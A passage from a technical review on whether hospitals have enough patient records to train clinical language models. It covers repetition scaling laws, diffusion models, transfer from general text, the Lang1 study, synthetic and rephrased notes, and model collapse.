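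Kim and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, which is closer to what most hospitals would do. They trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Used together, the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the eight copies because the model with more data used the original settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the 73-billion-token model might have gained from them too.

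To see how long such gains last as data grow, Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data scaling law to each method. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24. If that holds, better training has the same effect as making an archive of any size a few times larger, but it doesn't change how much a model gains from doubling the archive.

### Random masking

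Another approach is to change the text slightly on each pass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests a simple version called masked-input regularization. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the ordinary text and from a copy in which a blank marker replaces some of the tokens. The model can't rely on memorising the exact sequence when it predicts from the copy, because part of the sequence is missing.

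The researchers added masking to models that already had strong weight decay. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss fell by about 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. At 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique data. The gain is modest, and each training step needs an extra pass through the network. But the gain adds to the one from weight decay, and masking doesn't slow the finished model.

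That estimate relies on a scaling law they call SoftQ, which describes the best loss a developer can reach with N parameters and U unique tokens after tuning everything else:

L(N, U) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Like the formula in *Skaling*, SoftQ lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. The researchers fitted SoftQ and Chinchilla's formula to runs with 300 million tokens or fewer, then used both to forecast the runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula.

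Other kinds of random change mostly limit the damage from too many passes. On the Korean text, replacing some tokens with random ones cut the smaller model's late rise in loss from 2.83 to 1.58 nats, but lowered its best loss only from 4.97 to 4.84. Early stopping alone would have avoided the rise. When Chai and Xiong split words into tokens differently on each pass, the loss was slightly higher at four passes or fewer but 0.154 bits per byte lower at sixteen.

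### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are trained entirely by masking. Each training step hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model fills in the gaps using the text on both sides. The same document can be masked in a huge number of ways, so the model can keep learning from repeats of it for much longer.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares diffusion models with ordinary ones, which predict text from left to right. When unique data were limited, the diffusion models fell behind at first but overtook the ordinary ones after enough passes over the data. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total, beat an ordinary model trained under the same settings. If 150 passes over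 hospital records were equally useful, that would cast doubt on the premise that repetition soon stops helping.

But the ordinary models in these comparisons may have been poorly protected against overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the contest with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
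| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model did much better than the ordinary model with the standard setting, but the two performed about equally well with strong weight decay. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the small difference in the bottom row doesn't prove that the ordinary model was better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that ordinary models do as well or better with enough regularization, and attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens.

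Ni and colleagues disagree, arguing that adding noise helps ordinary models but can't close the gap. They may be right about training runs much longer than those in the later studies. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) doesn't settle this, because it compares the two kinds of model using the effective-data formula, which can't represent overfitting. For now, a developer with few records has good reason to try strong weight decay first, because it is a one-line change to existing software.

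### Fine-tuning on a few examples

These laws describe pretraining, and fine-tuning can behave very differently. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on worked solutions to teach them step-by-step reasoning. With the same number of training updates, a model trained 128 times on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science tests than one trained once on 51,200 solutions. Scores kept improving with more repetition even while loss on held-out solutions was rising, and stopped improving only when the model had memorised its examples.

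In this apparent exception, the models were probably learning a way of working more than new facts. A model finished only 24 percent of its answers within the length limit after one pass over the large set, but 89 percent after 32 passes over a smaller set. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. So repeating a few hundred cases might teach a model how to lay out a discharge summary, but it wouldn't teach it about diseases that those cases don't contain.

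### Repetition on medical text and patient records

The closest test on medical text is in Wang and Kanamori (2026), *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They repeated 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with one token in five coming from general web text. The best number of passes was about 11 for a model with 200 million parameters and 8 for one with 520 million. Using the number that was best for an 80-million-parameter model raised the larger model's loss substantially, by 0.85 nats. With court decisions in place of PubMed, the increase was 2.49 nats.

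Repeated training on patient records has given results similar to those for published research. Gao and colleagues regard repeated training on the same patients as inevitable, and their RAVEN models improved for 10 to 20 passes. Chai and Xiong's results on web text would suggest stopping after about eight passes for RAVEN's 144-million-parameter model and 428 million tokens. Patient records may therefore remain useful for slightly more passes than web pages, although the difference could also come from RAVEN's unusual training method, which predicts whole visits.

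Heavy repetition encourages a model to memorise individual patients' records, a problem that test loss doesn't show. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) produced this effect on purpose by overfitting a model to the records of 1,000 people.

This evidence supports the premise that repetition soon stops helping, if "soon" means somewhere between 4 and 20 passes. But this limit matters much less to a developer with many records per parameter. Comet-L had 136 unique tokens for each parameter, so its 12 passes give a z of only 0.08 and a predicted penalty of about 0.001 bits per byte. A model ten times larger would need about 74 passes at the ratio Epic's team recommends. Its z would be 5.3 and its predicted penalty 0.12 bits per byte, about as bad as sixteen passes in the example with 267 million tokens. Both predictions extend the formula well beyond the runs it was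 based on. If they are even roughly right, Epic could repeat its records with little penalty at one billion parameters but not at ten billion, and might do better to train several smaller models and average them.

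## Whether general models make domain data unnecessary

The limits on training repeatedly on the same records would matter less if a model could learn most of what it needs about medicine from the web. The fourth premise of the argument about scarce data is that neither general text nor synthetic records fully replace real ones. General text is a serious alternative to real records, because models trained mostly on it now do very well on medical tests.

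### Medical tests of general models

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants for doctors that draw on medical literature and guidelines. *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in 2026. It used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. These scores come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*:

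| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

Doctors also preferred the general models' answers on 100 real questions from clinicians. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, reported that OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method. One reviewer of the first draft also found fundamental flaws in the design but said the basic observation might be right, according to the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026).

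General models have also done well against physicians. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model, higher. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and physicians scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built that test and ran its own models on it, but Claude, a rival's model, also beat the physicians.

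Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of experts, was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. The study passed peer review but took place under simulated conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

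In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Satalkin (2026) used 150 invented consultations in Polish. Doctorina, a specialised system, matched the reference diagnosis in 82 percent of them, while eight physicians matched it in 57 percent. The general model Kimi K3 came second on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 narrowly led on managing the patient's care.

When a model beats doctors at diagnosis without training on a hospital's archive, there is strong reason to doubt that it needs the archive. But these tests mostly cover published medical knowledge. None of them measures whether a model can predict that a particular patient will be back in hospital within a month, or that an insurer will refuse to pay. The two assistants that general models outperformed were built around medical literature, so those comparisons don't test the value of training on patient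 records. Ido Wolf, the oncologist who wrote the Jerusalem Post article, argues strongly for general models but still expects that models based on hospital data may have a place.

### How much domain data general pretraining is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the value of general text as an amount of domain data, using Python code as the domain. They pretrained models on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on different amounts of Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, then calculated how much more Python those models would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this extra amount the effective data transferred.

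For example, they fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining on text was worth roughly 1,000 times that much Python, or about 300 million characters. Where Python was scarce, the results followed a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of domain data in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For the step from text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. (The formula gives a multiple of about 475 for the example above, so it can be off by a factor of two.)

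The small α means that the value of pretraining hardly grows with the amount of domain data. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5. General pretraining is thus like a head start of nearly fixed length, which counts for a lot beside a small archive and for little beside a large one. With one billion parameters, the formula gives:

| Domain data (characters) | Effective data transferred | Total effective data, as a multiple of domain data |
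|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.6 billion | about 600 |
| 10 million | 0.9 billion | 92 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 15 |
| 1 billion | 2.1 billion | 3 |

The last row stretches the formula, since it describes only cases where the transferred data far exceed the domain data.

D_T depends more on model size than on the amount of domain data. Ten times as many parameters raise it by a factor of 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in domain data would. Models trained only on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models fine-tuned on the same Python kept improving. This counts against the conclusion that fields with few records gain less from scaling, because such a field could keep benefiting from larger general models without collecting more data.

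Closely related text helps, but less than one might expect. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on half ordinary text and half code in programming languages other than Python. For learning Python, this was worth about ten times as much as pretraining on text alone. They called the gain modest and concluded that training on the language of interest is much better. In medicine, published research might correspond to the other programming languages, and hospital notes to Python.

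Pretraining can even hurt performance when domain data are plentiful. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The researchers call this ossification, as if pretraining had made the parameters too rigid to adapt. They didn't try hard to fix it, and larger models may not have the problem.

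These constants are for Python, and clinical notes would have different ones. The formula also has no term for the amount of general text, and developers now pretrain on thousands of times more of it. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead treats test loss as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning data, which would suit current models better.

### Mixing a scarce corpus with an abundant one

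A developer can also combine the two kinds of data from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. Each training set mixed a scarce corpus, repeated during training, with general text used only once. The scarce corpora included German, Swahili, mathematical web pages and scientific papers, cut to sizes between 10 million and a few billion tokens.

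If h is the scarce corpus's share of the training tokens, the number of passes over it is:

r = h × total training tokens / unique scarce tokens

When scarce data was mixed with general text, the best number of passes over the scarce data was as high as 15 to 20, well above the four that developers often take as a limit. The general text supplies new examples throughout training, which makes the scarce ones harder to memorise. A model of 539 million parameters with 50 million tokens of German did best when German made up only 1.9 percent of its training data, or about 20 passes over the German text in a run of about 54 billion tokens.

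Their law for a model of fixed size first adds up the useful data:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × S

D_total is the number of training tokens, and S is the effective amount of scarce data, calculated with the same kind of levelling-off formula that researchers use for repetition alone. The constant τ sets how much a scarce token is worth compared with a general one. The loss on the scarce domain is then:

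L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

The last term is a penalty for giving the scarce corpus a large share. A longer version adds model size:

L = E + C / N^β + B × N^δ / D_eff^α + γ × h

Sedova and colleagues fitted the first version to the first half of each German run, and it explained 95 percent of the variation in the second half (with extra weight on heavily repeated runs). Predictions across model sizes were less reliable. The longer version, fitted to the smaller models and tested on the largest, explained 65 percent of the variation for German, compared with 59 percent for a law that treated repeats as new data.

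Like the formula for repetition alone, the law can't represent overfitting within a run, although in the experiments loss eventually rose when the scarce corpus's share was too high. The law is still useful. Choosing the mixture with it wasted a median of 26 percent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, while ignoring repetition wasted 88 percent. The exact number of passes didn't matter much, especially for the smallest corpora.

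Mixing in general text therefore gets more out of a small archive, but it doesn't replace new records. Even at the best mixture, loss on the scarce domain fell steadily as the number of unique tokens grew. None of the experiments used patient records. Wang and Kanamori's biomedical models, trained on a mixture that was only one-fifth general text, did best after 8 to 11 passes, so a hospital that wanted 20 passes would probably need a much larger share of general text.

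### Lang1 and five hospital tasks

In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters did much better than far larger general models that were given only instructions and examples. That was a fair test of the models of the time, but general models have improved greatly since. In *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, the general model Qwen3-30B easily beat an older clinical model with 13 billion parameters on most measures.

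The best recent evidence for training models on clinical data comes from NYU Langone Health. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the Lang1 family of models on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. The notes came from 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. Several of the NYU Langone researchers also worked on the *Nature Medicine* comparison that favoured general models.

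Lang1 was trained on equal parts clinical notes and web text. The one-billion-parameter version processed 314.5 billion tokens, so it went over the notes only about twice. Few hospital projects have enough text to repeat it so little, and repetition can't have held the model back. A seven-billion-parameter version did only slightly better after fine-tuning.

The five test tasks were predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic disease and refusal of an insurance claim. The researchers turned each into a multiple-choice question about a note and used the probabilities the model gave to the options. They fine-tuned some models on labelled notes first and gave others only the question. The test notes came from 2024, after all of the pretraining data. The results were:

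| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the tasks | Mean AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.852 | 0.767 to 0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes | 0.805 | 0.704 to 0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 0.725 | 0.604 to 0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 | 0.644 to 0.788 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | No | 0.595 | 0.494 to 0.698 |

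The comparison between the two one-billion-parameter models is the most informative because they also had the same kind of fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 had trained on about 9 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as Lang1, but its mean AUROC was 0.128 lower. The gap between Lang1 and the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret because the researchers fine-tuned them differently. They adjusted every parameter in Lang1, but to save memory they tuned the larger model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

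GPT-4o's AUROC is also rough. The researchers couldn't see the model's probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. Like a small number of simulations, ten answers give only a coarse estimate of risk, which probably lowered the AUROC somewhat.

The exception was death in hospital, where DeepSeek R1 reached 0.942 without fine-tuning, just 0.017 below Lang1. On the other four tasks it averaged about 0.67, compared with about 0.83 for Lang1. Jiang and colleagues offer the sensible hypothesis that published medical literature describes the signs of approaching death well, but not the signs of a refused claim or a long stay.

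### What clinical pretraining adds to labelled notes

Clinical text alone did not make Lang1 a good predictor. Without fine-tuning, its AUROC on the five tasks stayed near 0.5 throughout pretraining, even as its reading comprehension improved. General training in following instructions didn't help either, and the model needed training on labelled outcomes to predict well.

Jiang and colleagues measured what pretraining added by fine-tuning models on 100 to 362,259 discharge notes, each labelled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. Lang1 did better than general models of similar size when labels were scarce. It also beat a version of Llama 3.2 that had extra training on biomedical text, whatever the number of labels. The gap in AUROC was 0.179 with 100 labelled notes and smaller with more. Even with all the labelled notes, pretraining raised AUROC by 0.047 over starting from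 random parameters.

So clinical pretraining, like general pretraining in the Python experiments, seems to help most when there are few examples of the task itself. A hospital with several hundred thousand labelled notes could do without much of this pretraining. It is much more likely to have that many for common outcomes, which it records anyway, than for rare ones.

These results may not fully apply to other health systems, because the notes for pretraining, fine-tuning and the main test all came from NYU Langone. Part of Lang1's advantage could come from familiarity with that system's templates and abbreviations. However, Lang1 also beat Llama 3.2 at predicting readmission on MIMIC-III, a Boston database. Fine-tuning Lang1 on New York notes instead of Boston ones lowered its AUROC on the Boston data by only 0.012, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to NYU Langone.

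The researchers also cut each note to its first 512 tokens for a fair comparison with an older NYU model. The readmission notes average about 1,000 words, so the models read at most about half of a typical one. This might have disadvantaged large general models, which can handle long documents. When the researchers gave untuned models the full notes, AUROC did not change significantly. They didn't report the same check for fine-tuned models.

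### Newer general models on hospital predictions

The age of the general models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are far behind the best models of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of a 2026 frontier model on Lang1's five tasks. NYU Langone can't release the notes, though Jiang and colleagues plan a secure service where trusted researchers could submit models for testing.

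The nearest evidence comes from smaller models or different tasks. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a recent general model, Qwen3.5-9B, on patients in MIMIC-IV. They gave the untuned model up to a year of each patient's history in text form and asked for a probability. They compared it with XGBoost, the decision-tree method, trained on up to 1,000 labelled cases per task:

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | XGBoost, trained on local cases |
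|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.899 | 0.902 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.769 | 0.824 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.664 | 0.719 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.650 | 0.684 |

Much as in New York, the general model was about as good as the local one at predicting death and worse at everything else. The gaps of 0.03 to 0.06 are smaller than Lang1's lead, but a hospital with hundreds of thousands of past admissions can easily gather 1,000 cases.

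Lee and colleagues also built MedJev, which predicted death, length of stay and readmission better than Qwen3.5-9B. They call its predictions zero-shot (made without training on the task), but they had adapted MedJev on notes from MIMIC-IV, so it isn't a purely general model.

The general models' scores rose steeply with model size. Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.711 on death and 0.501 on readmission, and going from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters raised these scores by 0.188 and 0.149. A frontier model could close the remaining gaps if gains like these continued, but they may not, because even models with local training do poorly on readmission, and nobody knows how predictable readmission is.

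Frontier models have had some success on more clinical questions. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, untuned GPT-5 roughly matched a tuned open model at predicting events later in the same hospital stay, such as intubation or a positive bacterial culture, which a well-read doctor would anticipate from the notes. But *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that untuned frontier models estimated realistically how long patients would live, but generally trailed specialised statistical models. So even for predicting death, general models may have an advantage mainly where nobody has enough records to train a specialised one.

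### Published knowledge and patterns in records

A general model can learn from textbooks that heart failure patients often return to hospital, but not how often one hospital's patients return, how its doctors word a worrying note, or which claims a local insurer tends to refuse. Those patterns exist mostly in the records, although researchers publish some of them, and a frontier model may have been trained on those papers.

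*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* offers a direct look at what clinical text adds. The researchers let Qwen3-30B propose 20 candidates for each next token. They then adjusted each candidate's score using an older clinical model and the general model from which its developers had built it:

score = log p(new general) + log p(old clinical) − log p(old general)

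The last two terms isolate what clinical training changed. Although the old clinical model was much weaker overall, adding its signal improved Qwen3-30B on 8 of 12 measures. The share of treatment plans that an automatic checker rated free of risk rose from 63 to 71 percent, but the share of radiology report summaries rated free of risk fell from 65 to 57 percent.

When the researchers sorted common tokens by meaning, the clinical signal was strong for assessment words, cautious phrasing and the conventions of medical notes, but close to zero for diagnoses and basic medical terms. The general model had apparently already learned the medicine, but had learned less about how doctors write and make decisions in practice. The evidence is limited because the study used only one pair of clinical and general models and 100 or 200 test cases per task.

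The two kinds of knowledge work well together. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, took the coded records in MIMIC-IV and replaced every code with its description in words. They trained Mistral-7B, an older general model, to predict the next token of these histories, then fine-tuned it on each task:

| | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
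|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| Small model trained only on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B trained on records in words | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

Training on the records accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the untuned model. Starting from a general model added 0.01 to 0.02 AUROC over the small model that had learned from codes alone. Skipping the next-token training on records and only fine-tuning lowered AUROC on all four tasks.

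Gupta and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with new tokens that had no meaning to Mistral-7B, and AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. They conclude that the model was using its knowledge of medical language. This is probably right, but the size of the drop is suspicious because it left the large model well below the small one trained on the same codes. The version with meaningless tokens was also trained on records for only about 5 hours of processor time, compared with 85 for the version with descriptions, so it may have been undertrained.

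### Reading one record and training on many

Another way to give a general model access to records is retrieval, where software finds a patient's notes and puts them in front of the model when someone asks a question. The model's parameters don't change. A hospital can do this with records it already uses for care, and it needs no archive for training. (It still has to protect the notes if the model runs on another company's computers.)

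Retrieval supplies the facts about one patient, such as a drug allergy or last week's kidney results. For summarising a history or answering a doctor's question, that may be all the domain data a general model needs. But retrieval doesn't show the model what happened to thousands of similar patients. The untuned models in the tests above were given each patient's notes or history, and most still did worse than the models with local training, except in predicting death.

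Lee and colleagues found that MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but greatly overestimated that risk. Its average predicted risk was 31 percent, while only 2.6 percent of the patients died. That death rate can't be worked out from one patient's details, however complete they are. A simple adjustment based on 50 past patients with known outcomes removed most of the error in the predicted risks without changing the ranking.

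Improving the ranking took more cases. XGBoost needed about 100 to 200 labelled cases to match MedJev on emergency admissions and about 1,000 on readmission, and it never matched MedJev on death within the 1,000-case limit. A small clinic with few past patients would therefore be better off starting with a general model. A large hospital has enough cases to do better on the everyday outcomes, so the first half of the fourth premise holds for these, though nobody has yet tested the newest models. That part of the premise is much weaker for medical questions that published knowledge can answer.

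## Synthetic records, shared training and privacy protection

The other half of the fourth premise is that synthetic records cannot fully replace real ones. Two other remedies for scarce data address access to real records: federated training, which lets hospitals train a model together without exchanging records, and differential privacy, which limits what a finished model can reveal about any patient.

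### What a generator can and cannot add

Developers make synthetic records in three ways. In rephrasing, a language model rewords a real note. In sampling, a generative model trained on real records produces records for fictional patients. In simulation, software uses guidelines and general medical knowledge to create a case that isn't based on a real patient.

None of these can supply facts about patients that are missing from both the training records and the generator's outside knowledge. Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to 1,000 patients and three have a bad reaction. The observed rate is 0.3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.06 to 0.9 percent. A generator trained on these patients' records could produce a million synthetic records, about 3,000 of them showing the reaction. These would contain no more evidence about the true rate than the original 1,000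 records did, even though an estimate based on them would look very precise.

Synthetic text can still help a model learn. Several versions of one case are harder to memorise than one version repeated, and a generator trained on a lot of medical text can pass on some of that knowledge. Synthetic text can also supply labels. In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, researchers had a language model write 75,000 discharge letters from the coded data of 41,175 cancer patients. They then trained another model to extract such data from text, using the coded data as the correct answers for each letter. They had only 30 real letters to test it on.

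### Scaling curves for synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models in a study that measured data scaling curves for synthetic web text. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrote web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers, and wrote new "textbooks" on topics taken from the web. The researchers then trained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens of different mixtures. Curves fitted to the runs with 100 billion tokens or fewer predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4 percent.

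| Training data | Compared with ordinary web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens, at large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Higher loss |

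Training worked best when about 30 percent of the text was rephrased. A generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. This is convenient for a hospital, which could run the 8-billion-parameter generator on its own computers.

The fitted irreducible loss was also lower for every mixture than for web text alone. Irreducible loss should depend only on the test text, so the fitted values probably include extra loss from training on text that differs from the test text. A mixture can reduce this extra loss without making the test text any more predictable.

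A five- to tenfold reduction would greatly help a field with few records, but real text was not scarce in these experiments. The reduction was in tokens processed, and part of it may have come from cleaning up unfiltered web pages. A hospital would be adding rephrased versions of notes it already trains on, so it would need to know whether rephrasing works better than another pass over the original notes. This experiment did not include that comparison.

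### Millions of rephrased clinical notes

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases. Models trained and tested on the rewritten notes predicted death in hospital, readmission and the broad category used for billing about as well as models trained and tested on the originals.

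Assigning detailed diagnosis codes was harder. On rewritten notes, the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model finds, fell by 4 to 10 percent because the rewriting had dropped details. In a small check of notes longer than 2,000 words, one generator's versions kept only 31 percent of the facts in the originals. Rewriting the notes in chunks of about 150 words raised this to 79 percent. But the share of statements that the original note supported fell from 90 to 87 percent, because the rewritten chunks sometimes included guesses about what the other chunks contained.

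Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, reduced such errors by having a small medical model first mark the terms that the generator must not change. They also calculated a limit on the remaining damage:

share of critical terms altered ≤ r × ε + (1 − r) × p

Here r is the share of critical terms that the small model marks, ε is how often the generator changes a marked term, and p is how often it changes an unmarked one. This ε is not the privacy parameter discussed below. If r is 0.8, ε is 0.02 and p is 0.2, the share of critical terms that are altered falls from 20 percent to at most 5.6 percent.

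Rewritten notes were more useful when added to the real ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on both and tested it on real notes, the F1 score for 391 rare diagnosis codes rose from 0.036 to 0.104, which is still very poor. The score for all codes together rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. The rare codes had appeared just ten times each, so the extra wordings may have helped the model recognise them. But the comparison was with training on the real notes alone, so giving the rare cases more weight in training might have had some of the same effect.

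Rephrasing does not improve access to records, because whoever rewrites a note must already have the original. Liu and colleagues also state that rephrasing gives up privacy protection.

### When training on model output goes wrong

Sampling records from a generator is more likely to protect privacy, although a generator that has memorised its training records can reproduce them. Training on these samples also risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output become steadily less accurate and produce less varied output.

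Synthetic records can begin to lose rare findings through chance alone. A finding that occurs in one of every 10,000 reports has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. The next model, if trained only on that sample, would have no examples of the finding. Generators also tend to favour common phrases, which speeds up the loss.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, produced collapse on purpose. They fine-tuned a language model on real clinical notes, had it write new ones, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the cycle. These are the results for a collection of 790 notes, with the loss calculated from the perplexity:

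| Stage | Perplexity on real notes | Loss on real notes (nats) | Different medical terms in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 17 | 2.86 | 656 |
| Generation 1 | 81 | 4.39 | 464 |
| Generation 2 | 214 | 5.36 | 379 |
| Generation 3 | 440 | 6.09 | 303 |
| Generation 4 | 787 | 6.67 | 222 |

The loss rose by 1.5 nats in the first generation. In a separate experiment, models trained on earlier models' reports wrote reports on real chest X-rays. The share of reports that gave false reassurance about a serious finding rose from 13 to 40 percent. The results for notes are safer to rely on, because some of the X-ray results are hard to reconcile. By the fourth generation, the models reportedly called 95 percent of the images normal and also found a collapsed lung in 95 percent of them.

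Raising the number of generated reports from 10,000 to 25,000 did not help, and average perplexity rose from 212 to 347. Mixing in real reports slowed the decline, especially at higher shares, as did filtering the synthetic ones for quality. But even when a quarter of the reports were real and the synthetic ones were filtered, the final vocabulary was only 93 words, compared with 3,611 at the start of the run without real data.

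This was close to a worst case, because each model without real data learned only from its predecessor and nobody corrected the text in between. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from a single round of training on rephrased web pages, though training on the textbook-style text they generated did show signs of collapse. When Liu and colleagues rephrased notes five times in a row with the same generator, readmission predictions held steady but diagnosis coding gradually got worse. The danger therefore seems greatest when developers retrain the generator on its own output for several rounds, with few or no real records to correct it.

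Hospitals may move towards those conditions unintentionally. He et al. cite a survey in which nearly a third of American hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024. If doctors approve AI drafts with little editing, some of the records later treated as real will be model output. Hospitals would be wise to record which passages a model wrote.

### Simulated patients

Simulation can teach a model a skill, because a skill doesn't depend on facts about particular patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients. Software played the patient, a language model graded each transcript, and the training rewarded behaviour that earned higher grades.

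Psychiatrists then acted out 60 cases, once with the trained model and once with the original, without knowing which was which. Other psychiatrists scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. They judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68 percent of encounters, compared with 33 percent for the original. It also interviewed more thoroughly, taking a median of 60 turns instead of 8. But it recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 47 percent of encounters. In a separate set of deliberately difficult simulated cases, it underestimated the urgency of acute risks 13 percent of the time, down from 31 percent.

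A model can learn to ask about past treatment from a grading rubric and general medical knowledge. But invented patients can show it how often real patients with a certain history relapse only if someone already knows the rate and builds it into the records. The second half of the fourth premise therefore holds for patterns that exist only in patient records, but is much weaker for interviewing, rewording and producing labels.

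### Training across hospitals

In federated training, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns the changed parameters. The server averages them, usually giving larger hospitals more weight, and sends out the result for another round:

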